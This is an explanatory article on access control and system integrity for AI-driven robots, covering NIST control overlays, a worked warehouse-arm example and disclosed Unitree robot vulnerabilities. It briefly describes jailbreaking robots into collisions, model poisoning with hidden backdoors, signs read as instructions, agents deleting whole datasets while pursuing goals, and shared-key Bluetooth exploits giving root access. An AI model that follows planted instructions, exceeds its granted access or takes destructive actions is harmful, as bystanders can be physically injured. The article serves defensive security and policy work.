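# Access control and system integrity for AI systems that move machines

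## What access control and system integrity mean when software moves a machine

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use a system and what each may do. A system has integrity when nobody has altered its software, settings, data or commands without permission. Both ideas come from ordinary computing, where a failure usually results in the loss of information, money or time, such as when a stranger reads a private conversation or a corrupted file takes a website down.

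An embodied AI system senses the physical world and acts on it through actuators, the powered parts (motors, valves, brakes) that turn a signal into motion or force. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and humanoid robots can all be embodied AI systems. Some run on a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. If an intruder takes over such a machine, or a damaged settings file goes unnoticed, someone may get hurt. Only some of the requirements that engineers wrote for software apply to these machines unchanged.

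### The basic terms

Most of the terms come from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization is the next step, deciding whether the identified party may do a particular thing. Under least privilege, according to NIST's *least privilege* entry, a system gives each user or program only the minimum access its task needs. A digital signature is a cryptographic result sent with a piece of data. NIST's *digital signature* entry explains that it lets the recipient verify where the data came from and that it has not changed. Secure boot applies the same idea when a device starts up. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes it as a way of limiting which software may run during startup, with default settings that block unsigned and unknown code.

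Two more terms, safety function and safe state, come from machine safety. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, uses the ISO 12100 definition of a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The safe state is the condition the function brings about, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. The guide's running example is a lathe. When someone opens its safety door, the moving axis must come to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds and must not restart while the door is open.

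| Term | In a chatbot | In a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A user logs in with a password and a code from a phone | A control tablet proves that it is the one paired with this arm |
| Authorization | A free account may chat but may not upload files | An operator may start a saved program; only a technician may raise its speed |
| Least privilege | An email assistant can read the mailbox but cannot send | The AI planner can request a gripper position but cannot change the force limit |
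| Digital signature | The server checks the developer's signature on a new model file | The controller checks the manufacturer's signature on an update |
| Secure boot | The server starts only an approved operating system | The controller starts only approved motion software |
| Safety function | No real equivalent; a filter on instructions for making poison comes nearest | Opening the gate around the arm stops it |
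| Safe state | An error message and no answer | The arm stands still and cannot restart while the gate is open |

None of the five security terms covers whether an action is a good idea. A valid signature shows that an update came from the manufacturer and arrived intact, but the update may still contain a mistake that makes the arm swing too fast.

### From an instruction to a motor

Suppose a warehouse worker types "put the full crate on the top shelf" into a tablet. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides the system that carries this out into four layers. Cloud services and data are at the top, followed by the algorithms that perceive, plan and control, then the operating system and messaging software, and finally the sensors and actuators. The request travels down through roughly six stages.

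| Stage | What happens to the request | Where a check on access could sit | What an intruder could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The worker logs in and types it | Is this the worker, and may this worker command this arm? | The login session, or the text on its way to the server |
| AI model | The model combines the sentence with a camera image and picks a goal | Which tools and machines may the model call? | The model file, or a document or sign that the model reads |
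| Planner | Software works out a path for the gripper | Does the path stay inside the permitted space? | The map, the crate's recorded weight, the camera data |
| Motion controller | The path becomes a target position for each joint, renewed many times a second | Did the command come from the approved planner, and is it within the limits? | The limits themselves, or messages on the robot's internal network |
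| Drive | Power electronics turn each target into electric current | Who may change the drive's software and settings? | Software, settings, the reading from the joint's position sensor |
| Motor | The joint turns | Nowhere: it turns with whatever current arrives | Only the wiring and the hardware, by hand |

Who made a request is clear only near the top of the control chain. By the time the request reaches the drive, it is just a number, such as a target angle for the third joint, with no information about the worker or the crate. The drive can check that number against a speed limit, but it cannot detect whether this is the right shelf or whether someone's hand is resting on it. The system therefore has to check identity early, check motion late, and protect every link in between from tampering.

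Software updates and remote diagnostics are other ways in, because they reach the lower stages without passing through the worker's account. Sensor readings also flow back up the chain, and the next command depends on them.

### Faults and intent

Two professions have looked after this chain, and for a long time they worked separately. Computer security protects against people who deliberately try to get in. Functional safety is the discipline of making safety functions work reliably despite faults such as a stuck relay, a broken wire or a programmer's mistake.

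Safety and security engineers use different methods because safety engineers deal with accidental failures and security engineers deal with attackers. In the lathe example, Apfeld and colleagues estimate how often people open the door (six times an hour), take failure data for each component, assume that the machine will serve for 20 years, and calculate the probability that the safety function will fail dangerously. The calculation makes sense for a relay, which fails at random. But an attacker can choose when to act and can disable a component and its backup together, which can't be predicted from the failure rate of worn-out switches.

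For decades, safety engineers could leave attackers out of their risk calculations because hardly anyone could reach the equipment. NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, describes early systems as isolated, with specialized hardware and proprietary protocols. Plants kept their emergency shutdown systems physically separate even from the ordinary controls. Manufacturers then replaced the old technology with low-cost Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices, which removed much of the isolation.

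The security specialists who followed brought practices from office computing. According to the guide, office systems put the confidentiality and integrity of data first, can be rebooted when something goes wrong, and use components that last three to five years. On the plant floor, human safety comes first, and the guide states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Operators there schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and equipment often runs for 10 to 15 years.

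Embodied AI makes it harder to separate safety from security. Feng and colleagues give the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker can fool it with well-timed pulses and make the robot hit something, but an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure without an attacker. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focus on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity.

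### What changes when the output is motion

The most obvious difference is that nobody can undo an injury, whereas an administrator can restore a database from a backup after an intruder changes it. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover from failure as a separate property of embodied systems because physical actions are typically irreversible. Reviewing logs afterwards, a mainstay of software security, still helps to explain an accident and prevent the next one, but only a check made before the movement could have protected the person who was hurt.

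That check also has to be quick. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to refresh its reading of its own body at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds. They also recommend a control cycle of one millisecond or less for each joint. E Lei, who heads standards work at the center that led the drafting of the motion part, told the newspaper that below 200 readings a second, a humanoid can barely move or moves awkwardly. A security check inside the joint's control loop has to fit into a fraction of that millisecond, or engineers have to put it somewhere else.

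Delay matters for stopping too. A robot moving at half a meter per second, the suggested top speed near people in the same standards, travels ten centimeters during the 200 milliseconds it takes to approve a stop command. NIST's guide calls for strict access control that does not hamper people's interaction with the machine. Requiring a password to use an emergency stop button would go against that guidance.

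A pedestrian beside a delivery robot has no account with its operator and may not know who the operator is. Unlike a chatbot's user, the pedestrian hasn't accepted any terms of service and can't end the interaction by closing a window. Access control sorts people by what they may ask of the system, so it has no natural place for someone who asks nothing of the robot but could still be run over by it.

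A machine takes input from its surroundings, which people can change without logging in. Feng and colleagues point out that false satellite signals can mislead a robot about where it is. A camera-driven model may also treat a printed sign as an instruction. A digital signature can protect an image on its way from the camera to the planner, but it can't show whether the scene itself was trustworthy.

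Safety training on text does not close this gap, because an instruction without a harmful word can still lead to a dangerous movement, and a language filter does not test whether the movement stays within the limits of the hardware or the space. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's risk profile may change once it has a body, and that managing that risk takes more than evaluating the model before release.

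Stopping a machine is not always safe. Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a motor and works even in a power failure, but a robot arm holding a heavy load over someone may need its motors on to keep it from falling.

### New rules, or the old ones applied

How far existing rules already cover all this is a matter of dispute. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles leave serious gaps. The NeurIPS conference published the paper under a blunter title, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*. They sort the risks into four categories:

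- physical: deliberate and accidental harm
- informational: privacy violations and misinformation
- economic: lost jobs, inequality and concentration of power
- social: discrimination, unclear liability, opaque decisions, unhealthy attachment to machines, and wider upheaval

Access control bears most directly on the physical category. Robots built on language models are vulnerable to jailbreaking, as chatbots are. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model stops following its safety training, and it can make a robot collide with something deliberately.

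Perlo and colleagues find that a proposed federal program in the United States would have makers of automated vehicles disclose how they trained and tested them, but that no regulator is clearly responsible for other kinds of robot. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally liable in the driver's place while a car drives itself. This approach builds on existing motoring law, and home-care robots have no equivalent. The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes furthest, since it covers many types of robot and confines each to a "defined task and movement space". Perlo and colleagues still find parts of it vague. It requires that it be possible to correct a machine at all times, and they ask whether that means live intervention or a later update, and who would do it. They also see a contradiction in record-keeping, because the Machinery Regulation sets one year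 for data on safety-related decisions and the EU's AI Act sets at least six months, but a manufacturer that keeps the records for a year satisfies both.

The larger gaps are common to all three jurisdictions. None has a process for certifying robots that roam through homes, shops and schools. There are few tests of how these robots behave, the rules on monitoring after sale are unclear, and policy on the economic and social risks has barely begun. Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, mandatory certification before deployment, industry-led standards that include "black box" recorders, clear liability for fully autonomous machines, and preparation for large job losses. Certification would come with a published description of how the maker trained the system, where it may operate and what protects people from it.

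The best reply is that the lathe's safety function is defined without reference to what commands the axis. The definition specifies a triggering event (the door opens), a reaction (a controlled stop) and a dangerous part (the axis). The axis must stop within 800 milliseconds whether a fixed program, a vision-language-action model or an intruder was commanding it, provided the intruder cannot reach the safety function itself. An existing family of standards, IEC 62443, covers keeping intruders out of industrial control systems. If a robot ships with one password for every customer, or accepts unsigned updates, the remedies are well known, and a manufacturer that ignores them would ignore a new law too.

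Extra layers of law also cost money. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry association with an obvious interest, estimates that complying with both the AI Act and existing product rules creates duplicate first-year costs of up to €600,000 for a typical smaller company. EU lawmakers accepted the broad argument for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a regulation in force since July 27, 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for workplace safety and standardization, describes the change as a late amendment that long remained contentious. The requirements are still unsettled, and the European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write them into the machinery rules, so even applying the existing framework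 involves new drafting.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) denies that there is a regulatory vacuum and wants new measures to supplement current instruments, not replace them. The gaps Liu lists mostly concern labor statistics, market power and help for displaced workers, and have little to do with who may command a robot. Perlo and colleagues write of an "alarming policy vacuum", but they also warn policymakers against recreating what already exists. The two papers are closer on the physical risks than their language suggests.

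*White Paper on Embodied AI* (ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, 2026) raises a harder objection to relying on existing standards. It says the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, still primarily addresses static, pre-programmed machines and does not account for models that keep learning after delivery. It also finds that companies improvise the rules on who gets remote access to a robot and its logs, and that functional safety and cybersecurity are still treated separately. ASTM develops standards, so it has some interest in finding gaps in them, but the point about learning is hard to dismiss. A signature shows that software has not changed since someone approved it. If a robot adjusts its own model every night, the signature check will fail every morning unless engineers exempt the learned part, which chooses the robot's movements.

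A draft guideline from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). One proposal would give the robots unique identifiers, which other systems could use to authenticate them.

The case for applying existing measures is strongest where the danger comes from the motion itself, in its speed, force or distance from a person, because a safety function can measure those. It is weaker where the danger depends on what the robot is handling and for whom. Perlo and colleagues mention a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. A robot could do that, or hand a kitchen knife to a toddler, while keeping every joint within its limits.

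## The US control catalogue and its versions for AI and for industrial equipment

US federal agencies take the security requirements for their computers from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that many companies also use. Each control in the catalogue is a single safeguard, such as a limit on failed login attempts. The current edition, Revision 5, has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. NIST adapted the catalogue to industrial equipment years ago and is now adapting it to AI, so a company with an AI-driven robot could in principle apply both adaptations.

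### How the catalogue works

Most of the controls relevant to a robot belong to two families. Access Control (AC) covers accounts, permissions, logons and remote connections. System and Information Integrity (SI) covers fixing flaws, catching malicious code, detecting altered software, checking inputs and deciding what happens when something fails. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which is an optional strengthening of a control. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce its permissions, and AC-3(2) adds dual authorization, under which two people must approve a sensitive command.

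NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organization to fill. AC-7 requires a limit on consecutive failed logons, but the organization chooses the number of attempts, the period and the response. It can lock the account, delay the next attempt or alert an administrator. Any of these responses is adequate on a payroll server, but locking the account on a crane could leave a load hanging with nobody able to lower it, even though the lockout complies with AC-7.

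Agencies rate each system low, moderate or high by the harm its failure could cause. NIST supplies a starting set of controls, called a baseline, for each rating, so agencies don't have to begin with all thousand entries. Under the federal rating standard, a system whose failure could cause significant harm to people is rated moderate, or high if that harm could include death or life-threatening injury.

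An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that any interested group can write an overlay, and that its writers can add, change or remove controls and fill in the blanks that controls leave. The example is model poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts an AI model to make it misbehave or to plant a hidden backdoor. Pillitteri and Vassilev first list controls that could help, including least privilege (AC-6), malicious code protection (SI-3), integrity checks (SI-7) and input validation (SI-10). They then compare the list with what the organization already does and look for AI-specific risks that its existing controls miss.

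### The overlays for AI

NIST does not think AI needs its own control catalogue. In its April slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), it expects that controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Most outside organizations that responded to a NIST inquiry on AI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) agree. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request was to extend existing frameworks with overlays for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi all took this position. Companies that already comply with the catalogue have an obvious reason to prefer it. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely thought the fundamentals of cybersecurity still applied but would need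 adapting.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI slowly. It plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and AI developers. It first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but by January 2026 the target was the third quarter of that fiscal year. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on October 20, 2026, lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. (The project was called COSAiS until an executive order in September directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) The volume on agents, which would matter most for a robot, is planned last, and NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027.

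The outline gives a sense of what the finished overlays will look like. NIST (2026) extends least privilege from people to services, models and AI agents. It suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, running model and monitoring program, with access only to the datasets, model files and computing power it needs. For configuration control, it counts the model and its software libraries as part of the system and warns that a minor change of settings can significantly alter how a model behaves. For malicious code, it calls for software to screen incoming data for hidden system commands, much as websites screen form entries for database commands.

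These are sensible measures for a robot's upper layers, but all of them protect data, files and computers. The outline gives only the names of access enforcement (AC-3), software integrity (SI-7), input validation (SI-10) and fail-safe procedures (SI-17), in a list that NIST calls incomplete. It omits failed logons (AC-7) and flaw remediation (SI-2), both of which belong to the moderate baseline that NIST assumes an organization already has in place.

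The outline has two use cases, résumé screening and predictive maintenance, and the second comes closest to machinery. In it, a model analyzes sensor readings, predicts that a part will fail and issues a work order. A person then goes to the machine to do the repair and can notice if the order makes no sense.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines an agent system as one that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. A warehouse arm run by a language model fits that definition, but the examples are of office work. Abaya, of the vendor Pellera Technologies, summarizes the concept paper's cases as an assistant that handles email and calendars, a coding assistant, and a group of agents that process expense claims.

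NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent system. NIST asks how well developers manage an agent's interactions with "mechanical systems, machinery, or Internet-of-Things", and, in a separate question, its interactions with people who are not using it directly. These questions come close to describing a robot and a bystander. NIST left both off the list of questions it told respondents with limited time to answer first. That list does include one question about how to modify physical environments to reduce risk and how far anyone has managed to undo an agent's unwanted actions.

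### Identity for agents

A separate NIST project concerns how a computer system can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying standards that companies already use, including OAuth, which issues tokens that grant limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The paper lists open questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

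An agent that controls a robot arm would fit easily into this scheme. A worker logs in, and a server issues the agent a short-lived token that authorizes it to move crates with arm 7 on the worker's behalf. A gateway in front of the motion controller checks the token and records the identities of both the worker and the agent. This would preserve the link between person and command at least as far as the gateway, whereas it otherwise disappears early in the control chain.

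One question in the paper is whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware. Robots complicate this because the same agent might run a small arm in the morning and a large one in the afternoon. Permission to move at full speed could be harmless on the small arm but dangerous on the large one, so the token would have to identify the machine as well as the software.

Booth and colleagues do not mention machinery. Their possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, all within an enterprise, and they leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the project, but NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes it as potential and open for comment.

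*Back to the Future*, a related NIST post by two of the same authors, describes the shortcuts that companies take with agents. People lend an agent their own password, so the logs don't show which of them acted. They issue access keys that never expire and work for anyone who finds them. They grant broad access because it is quicker, and an agent pursuing its goal may then delete an entire dataset or codebase. These shortcuts would be just as bad on a robot, and the same remedies apply.

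The post also warns against relying on human approval, because people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. This would happen sooner with a robot, since a single pick can involve thousands of joint targets and nobody could approve them one at a time. The post mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. A plan for an arm would need to cover where it may go, how fast and with what load.

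Booth and colleagues also intend to draw on SP 800-207, NIST's 2020 guide to zero trust architecture. Zero trust means a system never grants access merely because a request comes from inside the company's network. A policy decision point evaluates each request using the requester's identity, the condition of the device and other evidence. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource then opens or closes the connection.

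In the warehouse, an enforcement point between the network and the motion controller would stop a hijacked label printer from moving the arm. It could not approve each joint target in time, so it would have to approve a whole session or task at once. The arm also needs a safe fallback if the decision point goes offline, which zero trust does not provide.

### The overlay for industrial equipment

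NIST extended its control catalogue to physical equipment long before the current wave of AI. The extension, called an overlay, is an appendix to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023). NIST's *Operational Technology*, an entry in its list of overlays, describes it as a partial tailoring of the catalogue, with supplementary guidance, for equipment in all industrial sectors. The overlay keeps most controls, but where one could disturb the equipment, the operator can substitute a compensating control, another measure that serves the same purpose.

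Account lockout (AC-7), for example, could shut operators out of a running process, and in many plants they stay logged on around the clock. An attacker who knows a username could also lock the account deliberately by entering wrong passwords. The overlay therefore allows a plant to record failed attempts and alert its security staff instead of locking the account. It keeps the lockout for accounts and computers that continuous operation doesn't depend on, such as engineering workstations.

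Device lock (AC-11), formerly called session lock, hides the screen after a period of inactivity, which protects a laptop in a café. In a control room, the lock would force an operator facing an alarm to type a password before acting, so a plant can instead put the screen in a room that only authorized people can enter.

The catalogue's patching control (SI-2) calls for testing security updates and installing them within a set time. Industrial equipment often runs on software that its vendor no longer maintains, and the plant may be unable to test an update itself or to shut down to install it. In those cases, the overlay suggests measures such as disconnecting the vulnerable device from other networks, turning off the affected service, or "virtual patching", in which a separate device blocks traffic that would exploit the flaw. These measures leave the flaw in place, and sometimes the plant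 has to accept the remaining risk.

A malware scanner (SI-3) that wrongly quarantines a file may remove something a controller needs in the middle of a process. The overlay recommends checking first that a scanner does not disrupt the equipment, and setting it to notify someone without moving or changing the file. Similarly, for integrity checks (SI-7), a plant can verify software by hand if an automatic tool would slow the equipment down.

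None of NIST's standard baselines includes fail-safe procedures (SI-17), so an ordinary office system can do without them, but the industrial overlay adds the control at all three levels. Under the overlay, operators should consider human safety, the equipment and the environment when they choose what the system should do after a failure. According to its guidance, mechanical and analog devices can carry out the fail-safe response. This is useful because an intruder cannot reach a spring-loaded valve over a network.

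Apart from that addition, most of these changes replace an automatic reaction with a message to a person. This works in a plant with trained staff on every shift, but less well for a delivery robot on a pavement at night, where the message may reach nobody, or only someone an hour's drive away.

### The controls applied to one arm

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse lifts crates weighing up to 20 kilograms from a conveyor to a shelf, beside a table where people pack orders. An AI agent reads the orders, chooses the next crate and calls three functions on the motion controller: look, pick and place. A supervisor has a control panel, and the manufacturer can connect remotely.

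In the table, "unchanged" means the warehouse can apply a control as it would on a server. "Altered" means the control still makes sense but needs different settings or a different response. "Insufficient" means the warehouse could comply fully and someone could still get hurt in the way the control should prevent. NIST has not published such an assessment for a robot arm, and some of the ratings are debatable.

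| Control | What it requires | At the arm | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces its permissions | The controller takes commands only from the agent, the panel and approved maintenance accounts | Unchanged |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve chosen commands | Two people approve a higher speed limit; one person can always stop the arm | Altered |
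| AC-6, least privilege | Each user and program gets the minimum access it needs | Limits on speed, force, load and space, as well as on files and functions | Altered |
| AC-7, failed logons | A limit on wrong passwords, then a set response | An alarm for the panel; a lockout for remote maintenance | Altered |
| SI-2, flaw remediation | Test updates and install them within a set time | Install with the arm parked and empty, then test the stopping functions again | Altered |
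| SI-7, software integrity | Detect unauthorized changes and respond | The same check at startup; a different response if it fails during a lift | Altered |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that inputs have a valid form and value | A valid target can still lie where someone has put a hand | Insufficient |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Carry out a chosen procedure for each listed failure | The control does not identify which procedure is safe with a crate in the air | Insufficient |

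Dual authorization is the easiest control to misuse. In the catalogue, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. Dual authorization suits changes that make the arm more dangerous, such as raising its speed limit or shrinking the zone it must keep out of. The approvers should be two people, because if a second AI agent gave one of the approvals, a misleading label on a crate might fool both agents.

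Permissions for individual commands are too coarse to apply least privilege to an agent that moves machines. On a server, an administrator can let the agent call "place" but not edit the settings file. But permission to call "place" covers both setting a crate down gently on a shelf and swinging it across the packing table at full speed. The warehouse could grade permissions by their physical effect. The motion controller would then have to enforce the grades, because the agent may be the part that has gone wrong.

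The reason to change the lockout rule is that a supervisor may need to move the arm to free someone it has pinned against the shelf, and a locked panel would prevent that. The emergency stop button works without a password, but it only stops the arm. IEC 62443 has a general rule about essential functions for such situations. The manufacturer's remote account can keep its lockout, since nobody's rescue should depend on it.

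SI-7 covers both detection and response. The controller can check the signature on its software at startup, as a server does. Under an enhancement, SI-7(5), the system responds automatically to a failed check, for example by shutting down or restarting. That is the right response when the arm is parked, but if the gripper is holding a 20-kilogram crate above the packing table, a restart might release the crate, depending on how the gripper behaves without power.

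Input validation (SI-10) fails in a more basic way. The catalogue describes checks on properties such as length, format and numerical range. Suppose the controller accepts any target inside the permitted space, and a faulty agent switches every hundredth of a second between two valid targets ten centimeters apart. Each target passes the check, but the machine would have to average ten meters per second to reach them on time. A better rule would compare each target with the previous one, and an engineer could write that rule under SI-10 without changing the control's text.

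No rule about the message can reveal the hand on the shelf, however. The controller would need a sensor that detects people, which would make the check a safety function of the kind that machine safety engineers design. That is the main reason for marking SI-10 insufficient. It would be fair to object that the control was never meant to do this, but a company working through the catalogue would tick the box for SI-10 and find no later entry that requires it to check where people are.

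SI-17 at least addresses the right problem. It requires the warehouse to list the failures it expects and decide what the arm should do after each. Choosing the right response requires knowing how far the arm travels while braking, whether the gripper holds without power, and where people stand. But the warehouse could satisfy the text by writing "notify the administrator" beside every failure.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

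In December 2025, government agencies published guidance specifically on combining AI with physical equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and it has no legal force of its own.

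Under the agencies' four principles, operators should understand the risks particular to AI and train their staff on them, consider whether a given process should use AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The second has no real counterpart in NIST's AI overlays, which apply once an operator has decided to use AI.

The guidance goes further than either overlay on two points. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions in these environments, and it keeps people responsible for functional safety. It also favors designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This is good advice for a model that forecasts demand on a power grid, because an intruder who takes over the model still cannot open a breaker.

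A robot can't follow the guidance in full, because the agent that runs the warehouse arm has to send commands inward for the arm to do anything. The advice about safety decisions still applies. The agent can choose the crate and the shelf, while a separate and simpler part of the machine controls whether the arm may move at all. The guidance does not specify how to build that separation for a machine that an AI model steers from moment to moment.

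### Would the two overlays together cover a robot?

There is a reasonable case for combining the AI overlays with the industrial one. NIST designed the AI overlays to be used together, so that a company with predictive and generative AI can apply both. The industrial overlay uses the same catalogue and numbering. The AI overlays would protect the model, its data and its identity, and the industrial overlay would keep security measures from disrupting the equipment. For the warehouse arm, the combination would address most of the well-known ways an attacker could get in: shared passwords, unsigned updates, an open maintenance connection and a model file that anyone can overwrite.

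The first difficulty is that the AI outline assumes a system with a moderate rating, which excludes deaths and life-threatening injuries. An arm that swings 20-kilogram crates beside people could well kill someone, so it would need a high rating under the federal standard. NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption, and a company can always choose the stricter baseline. But the AI overlays would still tailor their controls to a less dangerous system.

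The overlays could also conflict on the same control. NIST lists the automatic response to integrity violations, SI-7(5), as a possible addition to the AI overlay, while the industrial overlay favors notifying a person. If the arm's model file fails its check during a lift, an immediate shutdown might drop the crate, and a notification would leave the arm moving under a tampered model. A better response would be to hand control to a small program that the agent cannot alter, lower the crate and then stop. A company that knew its machine could write that response into the control's blanks, but neither overlay would suggest it.

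A command can pass every security check and still injure someone. An agent may have a valid identity, a token that covers the task, intact software and a target within range, yet move a crate into a person because it has misread a label or mistaken a sign someone put up for an instruction. The AI outline concentrates on protecting models, data and computing services, and none of the controls it has tailored so far checks a physical movement. The industrial overlay was designed for systems in which commands come from a trained operator or a fixed program, and it concentrates on keeping everyone else out. Neither focuses on the step from an authorized decision to a dangerous movement, which is also where a robot differs most from a chatbot and from a conventional machine.

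The overlays also leave a gap for people who never use the robot. NIST's project page describes the AI overlays as protecting "information and users". The industrial overlay considers human safety, but a plant can fence off its machines and train anyone who goes inside. Fences and training don't protect a shopper who meets a cleaning robot in an aisle.

The catalogue can still be adapted for robots. An overlay can add controls as well as adjust them, any group can write one, and NIST has asked for suggestions of controls that the catalogue lacks. A robot overlay might start from the high baseline, express least privilege as limits on speed and force, forbid any lockout that blocks a rescue, and require a tested fail-safe response for each stage of a movement. Most of this would be new wording for existing controls, but a check on where people are would have to come from machine safety standards,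 which the overlay could reference.

Even a good robot overlay would help only some owners. NIST's AI overlays are written for organizations with a security program, a process for managing risk and staff who can select and assess controls. A hospital or a warehouse operator may have all of these, but a family with a robot vacuum has none and depends on whatever security the manufacturer built in.

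## Security flaws in walking robots and robot vacuums, and the US import restriction

People who buy a finished robot depend on its manufacturer for much of the protection that NIST's catalogue requires, such as logins and limits on which updates the robot accepts. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found that three manufacturers had left out basic protections: Unitree, a Chinese company that sells comparatively cheap robot dogs and humanoids; Ghost Robotics, an American company whose Vision 60 robot dog is used by armed forces and security teams; and SharkNinja, an American company that makes Shark robot vacuums. The researchers reported no injuries, but most of the flaws could have let a stranger move the machine.

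### One key for many robots

Like many robots, Unitree's use Bluetooth for their initial setup. A nearby phone sends the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network, and the robot should authenticate the phone before accepting them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found this check gave almost no protection on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree encrypted the setup messages, but the keys were fixed in the robots' software, and Makris had published them in July 2025. The robots treated anyone who used the keys as authenticated. They also failed to check the setup data, so an intruder could gain root privileges, which give unrestricted control of the robot's operating system.

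A shared key is worse than a weak password because someone who extracts it from one robot can get into all the others. The key is part of the software, so owners can't change it. A guessed password gives access to only one robot, and its owner can choose a new one.

Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. But a humanoid like the G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms, stays upright by continuously adjusting its joints, and if it restarts in mid-step it will probably fall on whatever is next to it. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could go much further and plant software that copies out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware, the software built into the device. Even a good fix from Unitree might then never reach the robot.

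The researchers also described the flaw as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Putting robots on a separate Wi-Fi network, a common precaution, would not stop this because the infection would spread over Bluetooth. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to isolate the Wi-Fi and turn Bluetooth off as well. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He said they ignored his attempts to warn them before he went public.

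Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. It stopped replying in July, and they published their findings in September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

### A cloud service that did not check ownership

By 2026, Unitree seems to have stopped relying on one shared key for Bluetooth setup, at least on the G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found that each G1 EDU had its own key material, which Unitree's cloud service could supply. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), anyone with a valid Unitree account could obtain the key for any G1 EDU. The service authenticated the user but failed at authorization, because it did not check whether the account owned the robot.

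An attacker who had the key and was within Bluetooth range could exploit other mistakes in the setup software to gain root privileges on the computer that controls the robot's walking. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and describes an attacker who needs no credentials. This slightly overstates how easy the attack was. The robot accepted the first setup messages without Bluetooth pairing, but the later steps required the key, and in practice the attacker needed a Unitree account to get it.

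Laflamme also found a way for someone on the same network as the robot to break into it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes this vulnerability to a control channel that required no login, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that did not check where it put files. Input validation would have prevented the upload flaw, although it could not protect the hand on the shelf in the warehouse example.

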